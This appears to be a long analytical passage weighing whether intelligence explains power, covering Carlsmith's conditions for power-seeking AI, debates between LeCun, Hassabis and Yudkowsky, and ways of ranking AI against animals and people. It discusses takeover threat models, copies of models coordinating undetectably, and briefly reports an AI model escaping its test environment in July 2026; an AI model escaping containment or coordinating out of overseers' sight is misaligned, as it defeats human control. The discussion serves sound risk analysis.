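Grace thinks the argument from dominance misidentifies the source of human power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. He owes this to discoveries that other people made and passed on, and to systems such as banking that help strangers cooperate. Within a single society, intelligence seems to bring a smaller advantage. Grace cites a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

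If Grace is right, a machine as clever as one person would not gain much power from cleverness alone. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace allows an exception for work that depends on the single best mind. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10, the first machine to solve a 10 would be only slightly better than the best person, but it would also have overtaken humanity as a whole.

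The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes reaching a related view in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. When someone asked him what intelligence is, he said it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, which is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. The other person replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel adds that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel concludes that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get many people to work together, and that Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate.

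The Stalin example is a bigger problem for the informal definition than for Legg and Hutter's formula. The formula adds up an agent's results over many environments, including ones where it starts without an army or a party, so holding a powerful position doesn't by itself raise the score.

A weak correlation between intelligence and extreme power does not show that intelligence matters little. Among professional basketball players, height may be a poor guide to who scores most, but short people rarely become professionals. Heads of government may similarly have needed some minimum level of ability to reach office. Another possible reply to Patel is that people are too similar in intelligence for its effect to show. Grace doubts this because the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while she estimates the gap between an amateur and random play at 400 to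 2,800 points.

Patel thinks intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ is only modestly related to a person's income but strongly related to how well a country does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The national figures are weak evidence about causes, because richer countries also have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, and finds this more plausible than a single AI outthinking the world.

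This emphasis on groups may make AI look more dangerous, because AI systems can form groups easily. A developer can copy a trained model onto as many machines as it can afford. One reader of Patel's essay replied that thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue shared goals in ways people would find hard to prevent or even detect. Carlsmith adds that human abilities and values limit what corporations do, and that a corporation without humans would not have these limits. Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. But copies of a model don't automatically cooperate, because they can be given opposing tasks, such as negotiating for rival firms.

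Authority is harder to copy than skill. Copying a system that has no bank account, for example, doesn't give it any money. Grace notes that a person's power depends on whether others employ them, pay them and listen to them, and that people may choose to give AI systems few of these advantages. If a system's earnings go to its owner, it can't build up a fortune. But withholding formal rights is only a partial barrier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a system may have more technical access than its operators intended, or may influence the person who makes the final decision. Requiring human approval offers little protection if the reviewer approves everything without looking.

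Grace also restates the whole risk argument with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual and seek power, yet people don't generally consider them an existential threat. One could answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them. Grace accepts that this may be the relevant difference, but says the argument about AI then has to include it. She still calls existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

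### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith avoids much of the dispute about apes by specifying the kind of system he is worried about. It has to meet three conditions:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
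- Strategic awareness: this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

Advanced capability does not require full generality. A system that was better than anyone at hacking and persuasion but couldn't cook or diagnose an illness might still qualify. Carlsmith avoids the terms "superintelligence" and "AGI", and says that people sometimes use "AGI" to mean little more than "the big AI thing". But his condition is imprecise, because the tasks that bring power change over time. Skill at hacking, for example, brings far more power now than it did in 1950. He also doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and says he set his own low enough to include systems that might not be very threatening.

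AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, shows why he adds strategic awareness. It plans its moves using a model of the game, so it counts as an agentic planner. But its model covers only the board, so it can't represent the possibility that someone will switch it off. To be strategically aware, a system would need to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request fails the planning condition unless it uses the plan to choose its own actions.

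Together the conditions describe a system that could notice that power would help it achieve its objectives, and act on this. Turner's theorems formalise this idea, known as instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up. A system that does not seek power can still cause a lot of harm, but he thinks people would find that harm easier to notice and contain.

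A system could meet the conditions without causing a catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070 at about 65%, and the chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then at about 5%. This implies a risk of roughly 8% if they become feasible. A catastrophe would also depend on whether developers built them, whether they sought power in unintended ways and whether people failed to stop them. In May 2022 he raised the overall risk figure to more than 10%. These figures are subjective estimates.

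In 2021 Carlsmith judged that the AI systems of the time lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. This is probably no longer true of newer systems, since the OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment in July 2026 seems to have planned.

The three conditions leave out how far ahead the system's goals extend. A system can count as an agentic planner on Carlsmith's definition even if its goals are short-term. Grace argues that only goals about the distant future give a strong reason to take over the world. Someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game, for example, shouldn't spend the time gathering resources for improving at chess. A system could therefore meet all three conditions and still have little reason to seize control.

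### Learning, doing and the pool of resources

The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether advanced AI needs to be an agent. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, he divides intelligence into learning and doing. People call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults because of what they can do. An expert who can no longer form new memories may still perform at a high level. Learning and doing normally go together in humans, but AI developers can train a model, test it and then deploy a version that no longer changes. Chollet separated skill from learning to define intelligence, while Drexler does so to argue that AI is easier to manage than people assume.

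Drexler describes intelligence as a resource for solving problems. Some AI systems prove theorems and others design proteins, and people can copy them, combine them and apply them to tasks without creating a single being that runs everything. This view also makes self-improvement less mysterious, because AI research consists of many tasks, and AI systems can do more and more of them without any one system rewriting itself. In a footnote, Drexler accepts that powerful agents are possible and will cause security problems, but he thinks they add surprisingly little value because other ways of organising AI are equally capable.

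Carlsmith expects agents to be more useful than that. In a complicated new situation with few chances for trial and error, predicting the results of different actions and choosing between them helps a great deal. Running a company or a scientific experiment is often like this. Agency might also be a by-product of the cheapest training method. In his analogy, if flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables even though buyers would be just as happy with fire-resistant ones. He adds that a planner can consist of many parts that don't plan individually, so Drexler's pool could become an agent if someone connects the parts in the right way.

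Grace suggests that commercial pressure may favor AI systems that reliably bring about a result in familiar circumstances but don't search for strange new ways of achieving it. In her view, employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways, and buyers of AI may feel the same.

Learning and doing already look less separate than Drexler describes. The closest Brockman came to a criterion for AGI was a system that learns from its user. A harness that saves notes between sessions also lets a model gain knowledge after training. Drexler may still be right that developers could separate learning from deployment, but they would have to choose to, and customers will often want a system that remembers.

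### Catastrophe without agency

Another argument is that a system needs advanced capabilities to pose an existential risk, but people can supply the planning and awareness. Suppose a government has a system that finds software flaws, writes propaganda and analyses intelligence better than any expert, but only responds to individual requests. Officials decide which countries to target, in what order, and how to avoid discovery. If they used the system to establish a permanent worldwide tyranny, that would be an existential catastrophe, even though the system never had a plan.

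The officials and the system together still meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, but the agency comes from the officials. This matters a great deal to an evaluator, because a test of the model's own planning would find nothing alarming. The danger could also arrive earlier, since developers would only need to build the capability.

Carlsmith's reason for worrying less about systems that don't seek power is also weaker in this case. Such a system wouldn't resist correction, but the people using it would. Still, people can direct only a limited number of systems at once, and a large conspiracy needs members who might refuse or talk to the press. The more steps the officials hand over to the system, the less protection these limits provide, and the closer the case comes to the one Carlsmith describes.

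A disaster might happen without anyone or anything planning it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how systems that share a model or data could make the same error at the same time, and how the damage could then spread through services that depend on each other. An organisation might keep the legal right to switch off its AI system but find this increasingly hard because it no longer has a workable alternative. The most plausible accidents of this kind still look recoverable, so they would not be existential catastrophes.

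### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

Whether a system is general may not matter if people can supply agency and advanced capability requires only some powerful set of tasks. Still, two of the best-known AI researchers argued publicly in December 2025 about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that people are highly specialised and that their feeling of being general is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which he said humans are terrible at because they don't have enough memory to search through many possible continuations.

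Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system needs some specialisation, but argued that brains are approximately Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program), so in theory they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also amazed that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

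LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues). They argue that time, memory and attention are always limited in practice, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems and don't notice the rest. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

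Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Hassabis is describing what a mind could learn without practical limits, while LeCun is describing what it can learn within them. LeCun's version seems more relevant for judging danger, because attackers and defenders both have limited time. But it is less reassuring than it appears, because if humans are specialists, then specialists gained control over the future of gorillas, and a machine might not need general intelligence to gain control over people.

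*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported LeCun's views in October 2026. His main reassurance concerns motives. The Decoder quotes him as saying, "It's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate." That is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings a desire for power, but not to Carlsmith, who describes systems that would seek power as a means to other goals.

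LeCun also doubts that language models can be proper agents. In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he says that agents have to predict the consequences of their actions and that language models cannot do this. Goldfeder and colleagues add that errors build up in a model that produces text piece by piece. In the formula they take from a lecture by LeCun, a model that goes wrong with probability e at each step gets n steps in a row right with probability

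(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of finishing without an error is about 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500. But this assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. An agent that runs its own code and fixes what fails can continue for much longer. The events of July 2026 also suggest that agents built on such models can already take enough successful steps to do damage.

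The quarrel between Hassabis and LeCun over the word is a poor guide to their forecasts. In January 2026 both said at Davos that today's language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026), and Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" it. At Google's I/O conference later that year, Hassabis described humanity as "standing in the foothills of the singularity" and thought AGI possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. LeCun was still suggesting that language models aren't intelligent, because a system shows intelligence by solving new problems without prior training.

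### What each view would have evaluators measure

If general intelligence explains human dominance, a single scale of cognitive ability would be useful, and evaluators would want to know the level at which a system gains control over others. Comparing chimpanzees with mice suggests that a species can be much more intelligent than another without gaining any control, so evaluators might get little warning from a steady rise in scores.

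Grace's and Patel's views require tests of groups. Evaluators could give the same project to one copy of a model and then to a hundred copies that share notes, and measure how much more the hundred achieve. They would also need to record what the systems have access to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists the relevant factors in a schematic formula:

effective power = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here c stands for cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for resources, d for delegated authority, k for coordination and η for the surroundings, including safeguards. The function F is unspecified, so the formula can serve as a checklist but can't produce a score. Grace would add the total amount of AI labour and how much of it serves the systems' own goals. She also argues that AI systems should be compared with people who have the latest tools. In her example from 2022, an AI agent that made art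 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015 but hardly faster than an artist using the image generators available in 2022.

Evaluators need to score each of Carlsmith's three conditions separately, because an average could hide a missing condition, just as it can hide a dangerous speciality. But if people can do the planning, a system that fails only the planning test may be as dangerous as one that passes all three tests. Evaluators would then have to compare what people can do with and without the system.

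Drexler focuses on how people have connected their AI systems and whether those systems keep learning once in use. Goldfeder and colleagues also want to measure learning, and propose judging progress mainly by how fast a system acquires new skills. This avoids an endless list of skills, but they count only tasks that have "utility" and don't define the word, so someone still has to choose the tasks. An evaluator concerned with danger might choose the control software of a power grid and measure how many hours of practice a system needs to match an expert. The result would also help the evaluator decide how soon to repeat a reassuring test.

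## Ranking AI systems with animals and people on one scale

People often describe how clever an AI system is by naming an animal or a type of person. This assumes that machines can be placed on a single scale running from simple animals through chimpanzees to the cleverest humans. Yann LeCun puts today's AI below a house cat and concludes that fears of human extinction are misplaced. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed the measure of optimisation power, used a similar scale to warn that AI would go from the level of a dim person to that of Einstein very quickly. Both arguments work only if the scale measures something relevant to danger.

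### The comparison with a cat

In February 2023 LeCun posted that developers would have to reach cat-level and dog-level AI before human-level AI, and that they were nowhere near it, according to Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024). In May 2024 he replied to a researcher who had written about urgently working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun thought this was premature when nobody had even "a hint of a design" for a machine that could outsmart a house cat, as Econlib, an economics website, recounts. Cats, he said, have a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, and the leading AI systems have none of these. When the Wall Street Journal asked him that October whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called that "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot's *Meta's AI chief Yann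 LeCun calls AI apocalypse fears "complete B.S."*

He still held this view in the autumn of 2026. At Sciences Po in Paris, he questioned whether language models could endanger humanity at all, because their abilities are so limited (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). In Seoul a month later, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that progress is too gradual for an AI with superpowers to appear suddenly (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026).

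The inference from cats to safety needs a premise that LeCun rarely states: a system without a cat's abilities could not threaten humanity. The fact that cats don't threaten humanity supports this premise only if the system is worse than a cat at everything that could do harm, and a system that can write malicious software is not. The premise would also hold if every route to catastrophe required the abilities on LeCun's list. This is more plausible for planning, which is one of Carlsmith's three conditions, although people could do the planning themselves. Carlsmith's conditions also require a system to understand what would follow from having power over people, but a system might understand that without knowing how a cup falls off a table.

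LeCun said in Seoul that current AI only reproduces knowledge humans have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The second exception is important because software development is one of the main skills needed for a cyber-attack.

LeCun's view that people are specialists also makes the ranking harder to interpret. If humans and cats are both bundles of specialised skills, it isn't clear what it means for an AI system to rank below a cat overall. Perhaps he means that cats have components, such as a model of the physical world, that developers will need to build anything human-like. That engineering forecast could be correct even if a system without those components could do a lot of damage.

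LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, that he expects machines to eventually match people in all domains. His reassurance is therefore about timing and present technology, and the cat comparison gives no reason to think a later system would be safe.

### From the mouse to Einstein

In 2008, Yudkowsky placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein on a scale of intelligence. He left a long gap before the village idiot and put Einstein just above him. He thought that most people imagine the four at roughly equal intervals.

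The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explained the implication for forecasts in a 2017 Slate Star Codex post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. Nobody would have time to study a system of roughly human ability before a far more capable one arrived.

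The main support for this scale is that human brains differ very little from one another compared with the brains of different species. But the forecast also requires that a small difference between brains means a small amount of work for AI developers. Grace (2015) thinks this is a mistake in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which go hundreds of miles per hour while others barely move. The slow ones have faults such as a broken fuel tank, and a mechanic could fix one in an afternoon. Someone who has just got their first home-built car to two miles per hour shouldn't expect to reach rocket speed that quickly, because they still have to do nearly all the design work that the broken rocket car already contains.

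In the same way, the smartest people may have the same brain design as everyone else, with fewer faults. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence even if the design were very hard to improve. Grace adds that a dead brain closely resembles a living one, but nobody concluded from AI surpassing a dead person that it would soon be as clever as a living one.

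Her argument removes the reason to expect a quick crossing, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. It also depends on how much of the variation comes from faults. If a few small design improvements separated Einstein from other people, AI developers might find those improvements quickly.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

Past progress on particular tasks is a more direct test. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects several cases in which programs improved from the level of weaker players to the top level or close to it.

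| Task | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of about 1,300, a weak club player | About 2,800, world champion level | About 40 years |
| Go | Low amateur | Most of the way to top professional | About 25 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Jeopardy! | Lower end of the champions | Above the best champion, 2011 | 2 to 3 years |

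The quiz show Jeopardy! looks like an exception only because the program started at the level of champions. AI Impacts guesses that getting there from beginner level would have taken at least a decade. Chess programs gained about 38 rating points a year, and at that rate, going from a beginner's rating of 800 to the world champion's would take over 50 years.

These figures are strong evidence against the idea that AI always crosses the human range in days. But most of them come from board games, and the page carries a warning that it may be out of date. The programs also depended on slow improvements in hardware and on methods people designed by hand, so a system that improved itself might progress at a different speed.

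How long AI takes to cross the human range also depends on where one starts counting. In 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old who gave it a large head start. In September 2015, according to Alexander, no program had yet won an even game against a professional. In March 2016 one beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Progress to that level took almost twenty years counting from 1997, but only six months counting from September 2015. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random play and surpassed the best chess program within four hours of training. Developers had needed decades to invent the method, but a single training run then crossed the whole human range. A safety evaluator who examines only the finished system never sees the intermediate levels.

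### The width of the human range

If AI systems take so long to cross the range of human ability, that range may be wider than Yudkowsky drew it. A 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts notes that most people in such comparisons are better than average at the subject.

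Other measurements show much smaller differences between people. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities with a natural unit, such as running speed, and the best often did only two or three times as well as the worst. Both kinds of result could be true, because small advantages multiply. If a scientist's output depends on intelligence, good ideas and hard work, and the best scientist is 2.5 times as good in each, the combined advantage is 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 16.

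The choice of unit can also change the picture completely. Chess ratings use a formula in which a lead of 400 points gives the stronger player odds of ten to one:

odds = 10^(difference in rating ÷ 400)

If a hopeless chess player has an Elo rating of 0, an average one 1,000 and the world champion 2,850, then in rating points the champion is nearly twice as far above the average player as the average player is above the hopeless one. In odds, the second gap is more than a hundred times larger than the first, because the average player is favoured over the hopeless one by about 316 to 1 and the champion over the average player by about 42,000 to 1. Both units are valid, so the relative size of the gaps depends on which one is used. A drawing of a mouse, a chimpanzee and Einstein on an unlabelled line has no unit, so the gaps between them can't be used to estimate how many years of AI research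 will separate one from the next.

Alexander considers four explanations for why AI systems can take so long to cross the range of human ability. One is Grace's point about mutations. He thinks it leaves the larger puzzle unsolved, because a mouse and an average person still seem much further apart than an average person and Einstein.

Another explanation is that brains evolved for things other than chess. Alexander compares the brain to a $5,000 gaming computer whose owner can only use it to play Minecraft. If she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of Minecraft blocks, and it will be extremely slow even though the computer is powerful. Weak chess players may be using very little of their brains' power, so programs could overtake them early and still take decades to catch the masters. This explanation fits driving less well, because driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains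 did evolve to do, and Alexander thought in 2017 that self-driving cars had also stalled between the worst and the best human drivers.

He also suggests that machines might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, averaging out to a human level. For example, a self-driving car has excellent reflexes but may respond badly to ice or an animal on the road. He still finds it surprising that the average would fall within the human range so often.

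His last explanation is that human intelligence really does vary widely. On an imaginary "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI gained 20 points every five years, it would match the chimpanzee after five years and Einstein only after fifty. Brain size gives this explanation weak support. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. Chimpanzee brains reach 500, which is 550 below the smallest in the sample. He also tries the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The chimpanzee's score is five times the mouse's and the human's is only three times the chimpanzee's, but the differences are 2 and 5 points, so even with real numbers it is unclear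 which gap is larger.

Alexander thinks a wide range would be partly good news, since AI would need a long time to cross it in areas such as political skill. But evolution would then have hugely increased intelligence in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but which engineers can make bigger by adding more hydrogen.

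### The dispute over whether the forecast failed

Language models made the question pressing because for several years they seemed to fall between the village idiot and Einstein. In 2025 a user on X wrote that the tiny gap between the two on the chart was "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance. He added that language models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024, and that crossing the gap so far had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

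Some of his defenders thought he had conceded too much. They took the chart to be about the size of the space of possible minds, and to show that we can infer little about how far intelligence can go beyond Einstein from the differences between people, which seem enormous to us. A few years of slow progress doesn't affect that claim. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to cross the human range.

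Another defence is that language models cross the human range slowly because of their training data, and a different kind of AI could still cross it quickly. A model that learns to continue text written by people will quickly reach the level of ordinary writers because the internet contains a great deal of their writing. Going further is harder because there is much less text by geniuses. A related suggestion is that models make up for mediocre reasoning with huge amounts of knowledge, so they look more human-like in ability than they are.

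People who remember the older forecasts reply that Yudkowsky expected a sudden increase in capability over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He was describing an AI that improves itself, so his defenders can say that this phase hasn't begun. But then today's systems couldn't be evidence for or against the chart, and AI would provide no evidence that the human range is narrow. The defence based on training data is better because it is testable. Training that rewards correct proofs and working programs doesn't depend on imitating people, so progress should be faster in mathematics and programming than in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically.

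The length of a crossing matters for judging risk because it determines how much warning people would get. A crossing that takes five years, rather than five days, leaves time for several rounds of tests and new rules. Judging by the record so far, a crossing is more likely to take years, at least with the methods developers have used.

### Matching computers to brains

Another way to put animals and machines on one scale is to compare the size of an animal's brain with the size of a model. LeCun did this with a house cat, which by his figures has about 800 million neurons with 2,000 connections, or synapses, each, for a total of 1.6 trillion. He treats a synapse as equivalent to a parameter, one of the adjustable numbers in a language model. GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. LeCun concluded that the largest models may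 already be as big as a cat's brain, and that they must lack something conceptual because they are still not as smart as a cat.

The linguist Mark Liberman objected on Language Log that a synapse, with the cells it connects, is much more complicated than a single parameter. If one synapse is equivalent to a thousand parameters, the models were a thousand times smaller than a cat's brain, which would resolve LeCun's puzzle. But readers of the post pointed out that a cat uses much of its brain to see, hear and walk. A model that only handles text should therefore need less capacity. Liberman also noted that cats can't summarise the news, which the models can do.

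Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate the computing power of the human brain in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods multiplies the number of signals that pass through synapses each second by the number of arithmetic operations needed to imitate each signal. He concluded that 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21, a million times as many. He also stressed that someone would still have to write or train the right software.

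Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, used such figures in 2020 to forecast when AI would transform the economy. One of her reference points is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations per second for about a billion seconds, or 32 years, this comes to

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

Another is the computation in all the nervous systems that evolved on the way to humans, which Cotra put at about 10^41, a hundred thousand trillion times the lifetime figure. She gave little weight to the lifetime figure, which seems wise, because Google exceeded it in 2022 with PaLM, a language model that nobody would call human-level.

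These estimates may help forecast when developers could afford a certain kind of system. They are less useful for judging whether a given system is dangerous, because systems trained with the same amount of computation can have very different skills. For example, one that learned only to predict the weather would rank the same as one that learned to attack computer networks.

### Machines in animal experiments

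Matthew Crosby and other researchers took a more direct approach in the Animal-AI project, which put AI agents through tests from animal psychology. The agent moves around a simulated arena with walls, ramps and boxes, and gets a reward for reaching a green ball that stands for food. In one kind of test, the ball rolls out of sight and the agent has to act as if it still exists. In another, the agent has to first move away from the food to get around a barrier. For a competition in 2019, the organisers gave entrants the arena and the objects but kept the tests secret, so programmers couldn't train their agents on the exact problems.

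*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 AI agents, including the two best from the competition. The children and the agents did about equally well at simple navigation. The children did significantly better at taking detours, finding food by ruling out other places, and remembering hidden objects. Both groups did poorly at using tools. Saying only that the agents were below the level of a child would leave out these differences between tasks.

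In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues gave leading language models some of the same tests. The models received images from the arena and moved by writing commands. They solved some tasks without special training, but children did better. This supports LeCun's claim that language models were weak at everyday physical reasoning, at least in 2024. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the result may not hold for the systems of 2026.

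The tests can identify particular physical skills that a system has or lacks, but no cats took part in these experiments. Researchers would need results from animals on closely matched tasks before they could use the tests to rank a system above or below a cat. A cat that hunts by smell and sound may do badly in front of a screen, and a program never has to deal with hunger or a slippery floor.

### Whether animals themselves can be ranked

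Ranking AI systems alongside animals also assumes that animals themselves can be ranked on one scale, and some research supports that assumption. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) collected reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species: innovation, learning from others, tool use, extracting hidden food and deception. Species that did more of one tended to do more of the others, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as how much each species had been studied. A single statistical dimension captured much of the variation, and the researchers interpreted it as a general intelligence of species. It also correlated with brain size and with performance in laboratory learning tests.

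Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 36 species on self-control. In one task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then replaced the tube with a transparent one, and the animal had to go to the end instead of grabbing at the food it could see. Species with larger brains generally did better. But in 2016 other researchers found that ravens did about as well as great apes on the tube task, even though ravens' brains are a small fraction of the size.

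The evidence is weaker for individuals of the same species. If animals had a general intelligence like the one psychologists find in people, a mouse that did well in a maze should also do well at other problems. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) gathered 555 correlations between cognitive abilities in animals and found an average of 0.185. At that average, performance on one test explains only about 3% of the variation in another.

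The psychologist Euan Macphail went much further in the 1980s, proposing that all vertebrates other than humans are equally intelligent. He set humans apart because of language. When a goldfish fails a test that a monkey passes, the reason may be that the fish can't see the objects well, can't make the required movement or doesn't care about the reward. Experimenters would have to rule out all of these before attributing the failure to lower intelligence. If Macphail was right, saying that an AI system is less intelligent than a cat is the same as saying it is less intelligent than a goldfish, which makes the comparison much less informative.

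His hypothesis seems too strong, and it is hard to refute because a defender can always suggest another reason for a failure. But the burden of proof he describes is reasonable. The primate results suggest that related species can be put in a rough order, but LeCun and Yudkowsky each need an order that also includes mice, cats and machines, which differ far more than monkeys and apes do in their senses, bodies and daily activities. A bee, for instance, can count to about four, which some toddlers can't do, but nobody would rank the bee above the toddler.

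### Unequal conditions

The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied a similar concern to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Performance is what a system does in a particular test, and competence is the underlying ability. A person who knows a poem may fail to recite it with a full mouth. Firestone argues that researchers should put people and machines under similar limits before they infer a difference in ability. For example, slightly altered pictures can make a computer call an obvious cat a dog. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that such pictures could also sway people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second, so some of the apparent difference between human and computer vision came from the extra time people normally have.

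The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that people also use an inflated idea of human performance as the standard in these comparisons, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation". For example, someone may say that a language model doesn't really reason because it relies on superficial associations, without checking how often people rely on them too.

LeCun's example of driving shows how much the conditions matter. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and said he had completed it with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk took this to mean that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves anywhere. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, he said, while companies have billions of hours of data, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence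 Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He added that robots couldn't match an 8-year-old either, told readers not to even mention cats, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

One reader answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. That is a fair objection to the figure of 20 hours, since a new driver has spent years learning how objects move and how people behave. Another reader pointed out that driverless cars were already carrying paying customers. But neither reply explains the whole difference. All the waking hours in those 17 years add up to about 100,000, far fewer than the billions available to the companies. In Chollet's terms, the teenager probably still learns more efficiently.

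Firestone's and Buckner's criticisms are about inferring what a system understands. For someone judging danger, performance can matter more, because a successful attack does the same harm even if no person would call the system's method understanding. But a failure is little reassurance if an engineer might easily fix its cause, as when an AI system fails to run a power station only because its camera is poor.

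### Strange intelligence

Before LeCun used "strange" as a criticism, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) had used it to describe AI in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue that AI systems combine abilities far above the human level with failures that hardly any person would have, sometimes within one subject. They contrast this with "familiar intelligence", which resembles the typical human pattern. In their view, a dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI's is the strangest so far.

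They mainly object to the linear scale itself. Their definition of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's informal one, and they see the same weighting problem in any attempt to turn it into a number. One formula might give a system a general intelligence score of 3.56, while another about equally reasonable formula would give a very different score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also take up the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning about "savant systems", which surpass people in some respects and are deficient in others. AI systems may never go through a human-like stage, so anyone who expects to see one before superintelligence may be caught off guard. Yudkowsky's chart and LeCun's sequence of cat, dog and human both encourage people to wait for such stages.

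Some comparisons aren't arbitrary, because a system that does better than another at every task ranks higher whatever the weights are. A person is more capable than a beetle at almost everything an evaluator might list. A number can also be useful even though people could have calculated it differently. Economists have to decide what to include in national income, but the figure still helps predict how many people can afford a car. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that the loss of information depends on how weakly abilities correlate. In AI models, that has to be determined statistically, because it can't be inferred from the pattern in animals.

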